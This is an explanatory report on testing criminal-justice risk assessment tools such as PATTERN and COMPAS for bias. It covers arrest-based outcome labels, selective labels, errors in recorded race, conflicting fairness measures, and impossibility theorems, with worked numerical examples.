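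Most risk tools are meant to estimate whether someone will commit another offence, but their outcome labels usually record arrests or convictions. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, sets ten requirements for such tools in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*. The first is that training data must measure the intended variable. Arrest records do not strictly meet this requirement if the intended variable is offending.

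The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) defines PATTERN's two outcome labels. "General recidivism" is any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drink- or drug-driving. "Violent recidivism" is a rearrest for an act of violence in the same period. Among people released in the year to September 2019, 46.8% of men and 31.4% of women met the general definition, while 18.9% of men and 5.5% of women met the violent one.

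As the Council on Criminal Justice (2024) points out, recidivism includes arrests that never lead to a charge or conviction. It also includes returns to prison for technical violations. A technical violation is a breach of release conditions, such as missing an appointment, and need not be a crime.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wants the label to cover only convictions for new crimes. In its statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022), it argues that many arrests end without a conviction and that officers watch people on supervision closely enough to catch minor breaches. The Department of Justice had refused to make this change in 2020 because it lacked conviction data and because its figures were comparable with those of other federal agencies that used a similar definition.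 The ACLU replied that the Department should at least know why someone came back to its own prisons and could therefore already leave out technical violations, which is hard to dispute. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced that it was working on a reconviction label with the University of California, Berkeley, but a year later the National Institute of Justice still could not say when the data would be ready.

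Measuring reconviction instead of rearrest excludes arrests that prosecutors drop, but it adds the decisions of prosecutors, juries and judges, who may also treat groups differently. Reconviction also takes longer to observe, because a case can last many months after the arrest.

The choice of label can reverse the finding. The National Institute of Justice reports that some of PATTERN's general tools overpredict reoffending by Black men and women relative to white people, while some of its violent tools underpredict it. A tester who used only one label could therefore correctly report either bias against Black prisoners or bias in their favour, depending on the label. The violent tools also weight prisoners' records differently, so the label may not explain the whole reversal, but a test that reports results for only one label is still suspect.

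### How a calibrated tool can be wrong about conduct

Imagine two groups of people leaving prison, each with 1,000 members. In each group, 400 people commit another offence within three years. Police patrol Group A's neighbourhoods more heavily, so they arrest 80% of its reoffenders but 60% of Group B's. The recorded base rate is 32% for Group A and 24% for Group B, although the true rate is 40% for both. A tool trained on these arrests might produce the following results.

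| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated high risk** | 600 | 400 |
| Rearrested | 288 (48%) | 192 (48%) |
| Reoffended | 360 (60%) | 320 (80%) |
| **Rated low risk** | 400 | 600 |
| Rearrested | 32 (8%) | 48 (8%) |
| Reoffended | 40 (10%) | 80 (13%) |

A tester can see only the rearrests. In each category, both groups have the same rearrest rate, so the tool passes a test of calibration within groups. But in both categories, people in Group A reoffended less often than people in Group B. The tool therefore overstates Group A's risk relative to Group B's, and a tester could not detect this from the arrest data alone.

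Using rearrest as the outcome also distorts false positive rates. They are 46% for Group A and 27% for Group B when measured by rearrest, but 40% and 13% when measured by conduct, so the true gap is wider than the one the tester finds. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) makes the same distinction about COMPAS, describing it as unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffence.

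Adding inputs to a model trained to predict arrests can make it worse at predicting offending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) compares two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so that person has probably offended less. If the area itself has little effect on behaviour, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of offending, as the paper's simulations confirmed. If adding postcodes raises a model's AUC for arrests, the gain may therefore only reflect differences in policing.

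In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated the size of the distortion in four published scores, including two from the Public Safety Assessment. They began with the arrest records of 10,000 people in Harris County, Texas. Black people scored slightly higher than white people of the same age group and sex with similar arrest records, by 0.5 to 2.8% of each tool's score range.

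The researchers then estimated the offences missing from those records. They used national surveys, which ask people about their own drug use and drink-driving and ask victims about other crimes, to estimate the share of each group's offences that lead to arrest. Dividing arrests by that share gives the estimated number of offences, so 80 arrests at a rate of 20% would imply 400 offences. They assigned the unrecorded offences to people in the sample partly at random, favouring those with more arrests for the same crime. When they matched people on estimated offences instead of arrests, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 10.7% of the score range.

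The direction of that result is more believable than its size. The survey rates were national, not local, and nobody can check who committed the added offences. But the gap between Black and white people remained when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions.

Most testers will not have survey data, but they can calculate how many unrecorded offenders it would take to change their conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which had passed a standard test of calibration by race. The tool would have failed if 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended without being caught, or 30 if the hidden offenders were spread more evenly across scores. The calculation doesn't show that such people existed, but a pass that 20 or 30 unrecorded offenders could overturn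 is weak evidence of fairness.

### Are arrests for violence more reliable?

The case for using arrest data is stronger for serious violence. Police have less discretion over a stabbing than over a small bag of drugs, and surviving victims can often describe the attacker, so their accounts can be used to check the arrest records.

Beck (2021) made that check for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, using a survey of about 151,000 households. Victims of rape, sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault identified 36% of the offenders as Black, and 36% of the people arrested for such crimes were Black. White people made up 44% of the offenders and 39% of those arrested, a difference that was not statistically significant. The match was much worse for Hispanic people, who made up 12% of offenders in the serious incidents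 that victims reported to police but 21% of arrests. Victims could not always tell whether an attacker was Hispanic, which may explain some of that difference.

National shares can match even when the chance of arrest varies widely between places. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) covers about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for murder (73% against 67%).

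Geography explains much of this gap. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. The study suggests that police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less.

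The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because simple assaults made up about three-quarters of the incidents in the 16 states, and Beck's figures for serious violence exclude them. Violent rearrest is therefore a reasonable label for comparing Black and white people nationally, if it leaves out minor assaults. It is much less reliable for Hispanic people, or within a state where arrest rates differ as much as they do in Tennessee. It may understate offending by Black people, whereas the usual concern about drug arrests is that they overstate it. It also misses most reported rapes, because police made an arrest in only about a quarter of them.

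### People whose outcomes nobody could observe

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have come to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes exist only for people whom earlier decision-makers released. In the bail cases that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) analysed, judges released 69% of defendants without bail and set bail for the other 31%, and fewer than half of those given bail eventually got out. The data therefore had no meaningful outcome for about 17% of all defendants.

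The gap is easy to miss because the records look complete. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases and found that only 0.01% of the defendants who were denied bail had failed to appear, because they were in jail and the authorities could bring them to court. A model trained on these records without adjustment would learn that defendants denied bail are the most likely to appear.

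The missing outcomes can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants in Group A and 900 of 1,000 in Group B, and 15% of those released in each group miss court. If every detained defendant would have appeared, the rates among all defendants would be 10.5% for Group A and 13.5% for Group B. If none would have appeared, the rates would be 40.5% and 23.5%, so the data cannot show which group's rate is higher.

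Testers have several ways to deal with this, and each has its own assumptions.

| Method | What the tester does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Released people only | Drops everyone whom a judge detained | Detained people resemble released people |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to released people who resemble detained ones | The data include everything that influenced the judge, and everyone had some chance of release |
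| Imputation | Gives each detained person an outcome based on similar released people | People who look similar in the data behave similarly |
| Bounds | Calculates results with all detained people failing, then with none failing | Nothing about detained people, but the range may be too wide to use |
| Judge leniency | Compares the caseloads of strict and lenient judges | Cases reach judges at random, and lenient judges release everyone whom strict ones would |

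Reweighting and imputation fail if the judge knew something missing from the data, even though they look more sophisticated than dropping the detained cases. This is likely, because judges see fuller reports. In the Pennsylvania study, reweighting made almost no difference to the predictions. Overall, though, the way Steging and Zbiegień treated detained defendants changed the predictions more than the type of model did. A tester should therefore ask how the developer handled detained defendants in the training data, and should at least report the bounds.

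To see how the leniency method works, suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. Out of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 70, of whom 7 miss court, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 12 miss court. The lenient judge's 20 extra releases account for 5 extra missed court dates, a rate of 25%, compared with 10% for the strict judge's releases. Repeating this calculation for each group shows how often its borderline defendants, those whom only the lenient judge would release, miss court. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) cites research by Arnold and colleagues in Miami and Philadelphia that used borderline defendants to find racial bias in judges' release decisions.

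This comparison is more convincing than imputation because it uses real outcomes. However, it provides no information about the 10 defendants in every 100 whom even the lenient judge detains. It also gives wrong results if lenient judges differ in other ways that affect attendance, such as ordering more court reminders.

Selective labels matter less for a prison tool, because most prisoners eventually leave. But the review's test data for PATTERN exclude anyone whom another authority had asked the prison to hold, as well as 2,424 people without a current initial classification, most of whom had entered prison before September 2006. The results are therefore less informative about people serving very long sentences. The problem is more serious for a parole board, which sees outcomes only for the prisoners it chose to release.

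### How errors in group data change the result

Testers usually get their race data from someone else's database, and agencies record race differently. For their study of Harris County, Zilka and colleagues had to combine a survey in which people reported their own race, another in which victims reported their attackers' race, and county records in which it was unclear who had decided a person's race. The creator of the county database had also guessed Hispanic origin from surnames. The researchers found that their results for Hispanic people, who make up about 40% of the county's residents, changed considerably with their assumptions, and they warned that the data might be too poor for a reliable estimate.

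Police data have similar flaws. In the records from 16 states, officers often left the ethnicity field empty and listed almost every Hispanic victim as white. Comparing "Black" and "white" people in such data therefore partly means comparing Black people with Hispanic people.

Errors in recorded ethnicity can distort a bias test. Suppose 1,000 white people and 500 Hispanic people were never rearrested, and their false positive rates were 10% and 25%, a true gap of 15 percentage points. Now suppose clerks recorded 300 of the Hispanic people as white.

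| Who the 300 people are | "White" FPR | "Hispanic" FPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody misrecorded | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| Typical of the Hispanic group (FPR 25%) | 13.5% | 25% | 11.5 points |
| Lower-scoring than the rest (FPR 15%) | 11.2% | 40% | 28.8 points |

Random errors in recording which group people belong to usually make a gap between groups look smaller. Errors related to the score can make the gap look smaller or larger, and guessing someone's group from their name or address can cause such errors. For example, an address is related both to ethnicity and to how heavily police patrol the area.

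Self-reported data are usually the best choice. If an agency has only officers' impressions or guesses based on surnames, it can ask a sample of people how they describe themselves and measure how often its records differ from their answers. It should also report how many people have no recorded group, then repeat the test twice, first placing all of them in one group and then in the other. In the EU, Article 4a's conditions apply to any use of ethnicity data for this purpose.

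Bias tests also need to compare racial groups within each sex. In PATTERN's 2019 release group, 42% of the men but only 24% of the women were Black, while 31% of the men and 41% of the women were white. Men are rearrested more often. So even if rearrest rates did not differ by race among men or among women, the combined rate would be about 1.3 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people. PATTERN also scores men and women with different tools and cut-points, so a pooled comparison would mix results from two tools.

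Testing combinations of race, sex and age can also reveal a problem that an average hides. On the Public Safety Assessment's scale for new arrests, replacing recorded arrests with estimated offences widened the gap between Black and white men under 30 by 8.3 points. For women under 30, it widened by 1.7 points, which was within the margin of error.

Dividing people by both race and sex quickly makes the groups small. The 2019 data include about 98 Asian women, and at the average rate for women, only five of them would be rearrested for a violent offense. A percentage based on five people is weak evidence, but the tester should still publish the count so that readers don't assume the tool passed for that group.

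### Why a test needs local and recent data

Atkinson and Casagrande report that 79% of the studies they reviewed concluded that AI can or does contribute to biased risk assessment. They add that this result relies heavily on a few real-world datasets, above all the COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Those scores cannot show whether COMPAS works fairly in Wisconsin, where the judges in *Loomis* had no local study.

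Memphis and Nashville show why location matters. If similar people in both cities behave alike, a tool that predicts the same risk of rearrest for them will overpredict rearrest in Memphis, where police make fewer arrests, and underpredict it in Nashville. Since Memphis accounts for about half of Tennessee's recorded simple assaults with a Black offender, a statewide test could show that the tool overpredicts rearrest for Black people, even if it treated both races alike within each city. Testing each city separately would show that the difference came from local policing.

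Local records can mislead too. The Harris County data contain no arrests from other jurisdictions, so someone arrested in the next county appears not to have been arrested at all. If one group crosses county lines more often, its recorded arrest rate will be too low. State or national criminal records reduce this problem, and a tester should find out which records the agency searched.

A three-year outcome also forces testers to use old data, because everyone they study must have left prison at least three years ago. The people in PATTERN's review left between October 2018 and September 2019, so the follow-up ran into 2022 and included the pandemic, which disrupted policing and courts. The researchers also calculated the prisoners' scores retrospectively. Most of these people had served their sentences before earned time gave prisoners a new reason to complete programmes, so the same programme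 points may mean something different today.

A shorter follow-up gives more recent results but misses many outcomes. After one year, 28.5% of the men had been rearrested or returned to custody, about three-fifths of the three-year total. If police catch reoffenders sooner in one group than in another, a one-year test will show a difference that partly disappears by the third year. PATTERN's reviewers report outcomes after one, two and three years, so readers can check for this.

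Many small jurisdictions have too few cases for a useful local test. They can combine their records with those of neighbouring areas, but they should first check that police in all of these areas make arrests at similar rates for the same offences. Otherwise, they will recreate the Tennessee problem on a smaller scale.

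## Fairness measures and why they conflict

Once testers have an outcome label, a set of records and a group for each person, they can count four kinds of people in each group. Among people with a high rating, those later arrested are true positives (TP) and the rest are false positives (FP). Among people with a low rating, those later arrested are false negatives (FN) and the rest are true negatives (TN). Most fairness measures compare a fraction calculated from these counts between groups. Because the fractions have different denominators, the same tool can do well on one measure and badly on another.

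### Four ways to compare two groups

In the formulas below, A and B are the groups, and r(s) is the share of people with score s whom the police later rearrest.

| Measure | Formula | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | r(s) in A = r(s) in B, for every score s | People whose score would otherwise overstate their risk compared with people in the other group who have the same score |
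| Equal PPV | TP ÷ (TP + FP) is the same in A and B | People in the high category, whose rating should be right as often as it is in the other group |
| Equalised odds | FP ÷ (FP + TN) and FN ÷ (FN + TP) are each the same in A and B | People who will stay out of trouble, whose group should not make a high rating more likely |
| Demographic parity | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone in the group is the same in A and B | All members of a group that would otherwise get more high ratings, whatever they go on to do |

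The names vary between papers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls equal PPV "predictive parity" and equalised odds "error rate balance". It also points out that a calibrated score can still have unequal PPVs. Suppose that, in both groups, police rearrest 50% of people who score 7 and 90% of people who score 10, and that everyone in the high-risk category scored 7 or 10. If three-quarters of Group A's high-risk members scored 7 and three-quarters of Group B's scored 10, the PPV is 60% for A and 80% for B. A judge who sees the scores can treat both groups alike, but the label "high risk" on its own indicates a lower chance of rearrest for Group A than for Group B.

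Chouldechova considers demographic parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. However, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, 2026) stresses that the measure has a practical advantage because it needs no reliable outcome data. A tester can calculate it on a tool's first day of use, years before anyone can calculate an error rate.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

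Researchers were already arguing over how to define a fair test in the 1960s, but the current debate began with a news investigation by ProPublica. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept only those scored before trial. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records and looked for a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 5 to 7 labelled "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The reporters counted both as high risk because, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies pay more attention to both. The counts for Black and white defendants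 were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| High rating, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low rating, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low rating, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| **Base rate** | 51% | 39% |
| **FPR** | 805 ÷ 1,795 = 45% | 349 ÷ 1,488 = 23% |
| **FNR** | 532 ÷ 1,901 = 28% | 461 ÷ 966 = 48% |
| **PPV** | 1,369 ÷ 2,174 = 63% | 505 ÷ 854 = 59% |

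Northpointe, which made COMPAS and now trades as equivant, reanalysed the same data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company mainly argued that a high rating was right about equally often for both races, as the last row shows. It called the difference in error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different scores. Chouldechova later confirmed that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and that its PPVs were similar for both races at ProPublica's cut-point and at higher ones.

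ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly. ProPublica reported that 45% of Black defendants who were not arrested again had received a high rating. Those 805 people were also 37% of all Black defendants with a high rating, and Northpointe pointed out that the equivalent share for white defendants was 41%. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees a high rating needs to know how often such ratings are right, while a defendant who will commit no further crime is concerned with how likely he is to get a high rating anyway.

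ProPublica mixed up the two denominators in its reply to Northpointe. It wrote that 45% of "higher risk" Black defendants were misclassified, against 23% of comparable white defendants. Among defendants labeled higher risk, the correct figures are 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the error rate was higher for white defendants.

Northpointe also objected to the cut-point. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that the disparity was "starker" when only the "high" label was counted, with FPRs of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The ratio rose from about two to about three, but the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. A test plan should say in advance whether it will compare rates by ratio or by difference, so that the tester can't choose the measure that makes the disparity look larger or smaller.

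*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data, which neither side noticed at the time, had inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The published PPVs are therefore too high. The extra rearrested people had little effect on the FPR and FNR, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

### Why the error rates had to differ

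According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four research groups working separately concluded that no version of COMPAS could satisfy both sides while the two races had different rearrest rates. Chouldechova's proof needs only the definitions of the rates. It starts with a group of N people with base rate p.

1. The police rearrest N × p of them. The other N × (1 − p) stay free of arrest.
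2. The FNR is the share of rearrested people with a low rating, so the rest had a high one: TP = N × p × (1 − FNR).
3. The PPV is the share of high ratings that were right. For every PPV right ones there are (1 − PPV) wrong ones, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.
4. The FPR is the number of false positives divided by everyone who stayed free of arrest: FPR = FP ÷ [N × (1 − p)].
5. Putting steps 2 and 3 into step 4 cancels N and leaves the identity:

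**FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)**

We can check the formula against Cole's prison, where the base rate was 30%, the PPV 72% and the FNR 40%. The FPR should be (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × (0.28 ÷ 0.72) × 0.6 = 0.10, which matches the 10% counted directly.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are equal, so the groups' FPRs must differ whenever p differs. The only exception is a PPV of 100%, which means there are no false positives. The derivation does not depend on how the ratings were made, so the identity applies to a judge's hunches as well as to software.

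Equalising the error rates leaves the groups with different positive predictive values (PPVs). When Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores to equalise the error rates for both races, the PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. A high rating then meant a lower chance of rearrest for a white defendant than for a Black one, which white defendants could have objected to.

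### The same conflict without a cut-point

Chouldechova's identity needs a cut-point, so a developer might hope to avoid the problem by reporting probabilities instead of categories. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, ruled this out. They considered three conditions for scores between 0 and 1:

- Calibration within groups, in a strict form. In each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 go on to have the outcome, and so on for every score.
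- Balance for the negative class. People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class. People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions correspond to equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. By the theorem, scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

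Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If people with the outcome average y and people without it average x, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x. Suppose that the base rates are 50% in Group A and 30% in Group B, and that people without the outcome average 0.3 in both. People with the outcome must then average 0.7 in Group A but only 0.3 in Group B, so a judge could not use the scores to tell who in Group B is more likely to be rearrested. Rearranging the equation gives p ÷ (1 − p) = x ÷ (1 − y). Groups with different base rates therefore cannot have the same x and y unless prediction is perfect, with x at 0 and y at 1.

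Neither exception helps much. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it, and Kleinberg and colleagues' example of a tool that meets them gives everybody the same score. Perfect prediction is far off. According to the National Institute of Justice, PATTERN's general tool for men has an AUC of 0.775, where 1 would be perfect.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures for similar reasons. The share of a group rated high is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have an FNR of 37% and an FPR of 19%, a group with a base rate of 50% gets 41% high ratings, and one with a base rate of 43.2% gets 38%. Bargh therefore advises checking the base rates before relying on demographic parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of demographic parity,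 equalised odds and calibration. The paper defines each measure over the whole range of scores. At a single cut-point, a calibrated tool can still happen to rate equal shares of both groups as high risk.

The theorem in their title is that a tool that passes any finite list of fairness criteria will fail some other criterion if the two groups' data differ at all, even when base rates are equal. That failure could be something few people would call unfair, such as a difference in average age. Still, the theorem is a good reason for testers to name the measures that a tool passed instead of certifying it as "fair".

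### Working the identity on PATTERN

PATTERN has four risk categories, but the Bureau of Prisons groups medium with high when it awards earned time. Eligible prisoners can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, and those in the lowest two categories can earn another five. The National Institute of Justice therefore counts medium and high together as a high rating. Its results for the men in the 2019 release group are below.

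| Tool and group | Base rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General:** white men | 0.432 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Black men | 0.500 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Hispanic men | 0.423 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Native American men | 0.724 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Asian men | 0.277 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| **Violent:** white men | 0.130 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Black men | 0.248 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
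| Hispanic men | 0.152 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Native American men | 0.275 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Asian men | 0.088 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Among men who were not later arrested, the general tool gave a high rating to 41% of Black men and 19% of white men. The gap in this false positive rate (FPR) was small among women, at 13% for Black women and 11% for white women. Their positive predictive values (PPVs), the share of women with a high rating who were later arrested, differed more, at 54% for Black women and 63% for white women.

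Chouldechova shows how to convert an FPR gap into a difference in average penalties. If every high rating carries the same penalty, the average penalty for people in a group who never reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the group's FPR. Here, a high rating means losing five days of credit for every 30 days of programmes. If the general tool alone decided, eligible men who would not be arrested would lose an average of about two days per 30 if they were Black and about one if they were white.

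The identity can be used to calculate how much of the 22-point gap follows from the difference in base rates. For white men it gives an FPR of (0.432 ÷ 0.568) × (0.28 ÷ 0.72) × 0.63 = 0.19, which matches the published figure. For Black men it gives 1 × (0.34 ÷ 0.66) × 0.77 = 0.40, which differs from the published 0.41 only because of rounding. If Black men had the same PPV and FNR as white men but kept their own base rate, their FPR would be 1 × (0.28 ÷ 0.72) × 0.63, or about 0.24 (0.25 using the unrounded counts). Unequal base rates therefore force a gap of about 6 points on a tool with this PPV and FNR, far less than the 22 observed.

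The size of the forced part depends on which rates the tester holds equal.

| Rates held equal | White FPR | Black FPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | 0.19 | 0.41 | 22 points |
| PPV and FNR, at white men's level | 0.19 | 0.25 | 6 points |
| PPV and FNR, at Black men's level | 0.31 | 0.41 | 10 points |
| PPV and FPR, at white men's level | 0.19 | 0.19 | None, but the FNRs are 0.37 and 0.52 |

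The last row shows that the gap forced by base rates can be entirely in the FNR, so there need not be one in the FPR.

How much base rates contribute to the gap in false positive rates (FPR) also varies between tools. For COMPAS, giving Black defendants the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate as white defendants would put their FPR at 38%, so base rates account for about 15 of the 21 percentage points in the gap ProPublica found. For PATTERN's violent tool, the same adjustment would raise Black men's FPR from 47% to 64%, because their PPV is currently higher than white men's and lowering it to match would add false positives.

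At least part of the other 16 points on the general tool comes from the distribution of scores. More Black men than white men have high scores, so a single cut-point flags more of them, including more who will not be rearrested. If Black men in each of the four categories had been rearrested at the same rate as white men in that category, the published counts imply that Black men's FPR would still have been about 0.37, though their base rate would have been 55%. Lowering that FPR to 0.25 would take a different cut-point for Black men, a tool that ranked them more accurately, or both.

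The National Institute of Justice cites the impossibility results to explain why PATTERN cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. That is correct, but a tool could still meet at least one of the four measures, so the results do not explain why PATTERN's general tool fails all of them for Black and white men. It rates 59% of Black men and 38% of white men as high risk, its error rates and PPVs differ between the two groups, and Black men are rearrested less often than white men with the same score.

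### How close a tool can come to meeting several measures

The theorems are about exact equality, but few testers would fail a tool over a gap of one or two points. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR, in whole percentages, that two groups could have without breaking Chouldechova's identity. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. When they let each rate differ between the groups by up to 10 points, they found 199,314. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. The number of combinations was highest when both base rates were near 50% and the PPV was high.

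Black and white men in PATTERN's data fit that description well, because their base rates are 7 points apart and close to 50%. If white men kept their PPV of 0.72, FNR of 0.37 and FPR of 0.19, Black men could have a PPV of 0.74, an FNR of 0.39 and an FPR of 0.21. All three gaps would then be below 3 points, but the actual gaps are 6, 14 and 22 points.

This does not mean that anyone knows how to build such a tool. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes, for lists of people that met all three measures within a tolerance. Their program had each person's actual outcome when it chose the list, but a prison has to rate people before it knows the outcome, and the facts in its files may not predict it well enough.

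The room also shrinks quickly in less favourable conditions. The program found no acceptable list of any size for one Ukrainian exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. It also failed in another comparison where the rates differed by only 6 points, with 4% for girls and 11% for boys. Rates that low are typical of violent reoffending by women, so a tester should not expect the tolerance that works for men's general rearrests to work there.

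Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that scores can approximately meet their three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. For example, police rearrested 72% of Native American men, so if this group had the same PPV and FNR as white men, its FPR would be about 0.65. Even if its PPV and FNR were each 5 points higher than white men's, its FPR would be 0.45, still far above white men's 0.19. Splitting groups by both race and sex tends to widen differences in base rates. In PATTERN's data, the rates for these smaller groups range from 17% for Asian women to 72% for Native American men.

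A tester can do this arithmetic before anyone trains a model, using only the base rates, a tolerance and a realistic guess at the PPV and FNR. If no combination stays within the tolerance, the agency has to decide which measure to relax, and it should do so before it sees which choice makes the tool look best.

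## Choosing between measures that conflict

An agency that has to relax one measure needs a reason for keeping another, and it cannot get that reason from the arithmetic. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians disagree about what the reason should be, partly because some are judging the prediction, some the decision an official bases on it, and some the whole practice of jailing people for what they might do.

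### Equal scores should mean equal risk

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that calibration within groups is the only one of eleven proposed measures that fairness could require. He describes a clearly fair predictor and checks which of the measures it violates.

Hedden imagines a population in which each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to Room A or Room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses only the label, giving the person that number as a score and predicting heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden puts 20 people in each room and supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

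| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people, all labelled 0.75 | 10 people, all labelled 0.6 |
| Of these, actual heads | 9 | 6 |
| Predicted tails | 8 people, all labelled 0.125 | 10 people, all labelled 0.4 |
| Of these, actual heads | 1 | 4 |
| **Base rate** | 50% | 50% |
| **FPR** | 3 ÷ 10 = 30% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| **FNR** | 1 ÷ 10 = 10% | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| **PPV** | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |

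The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results do not explain these gaps. The predictor is calibrated, because a label of 0.6 means the same in either room, but it fails all the other measures. Since the predictor is plainly fair, Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, though they may be evidence of some other unfairness.

The gaps arise because Room A has mostly clear cases, with chances far from 0.5, while Room B has only close calls. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) brought this problem, called infra-marginality, into the debate about algorithms. A cut-point matters most to people at the margin, just above or below it. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-point, so it depends on how risk is spread within the group. Two groups can therefore face the same rule and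 have different error rates.

An error rate can improve while people's treatment gets worse. Suppose that 100 defendants from one group would stay out of trouble if released, and a tool rates 40 of them high risk, a false positive rate (FPR) of 40%. The police then start arresting members of that group for trivial offences. This brings to court another 100 people who would also stay out of trouble, and the tool rates them all low risk. The FPR falls to 20%, although the original 40 are no better off and the 100 new defendants are worse off.

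*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three colleagues, who argue that there are morally different kinds of prediction, which need different fairness constraints. For instance, a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a prisoner's score is based on what happened to other people with similar files. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and records. But he maintains that if even one fair predictor violates a measure, fairness does not require that measure.

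Hedden's logic is sound, but it is less reassuring to a tester than it seems, because nobody has the true labels for real people. He also concedes that real groups with equal base rates probably have similar spreads of risk, so a large gap in error rates between two such groups is harder to explain without bias than the gap between his rooms.

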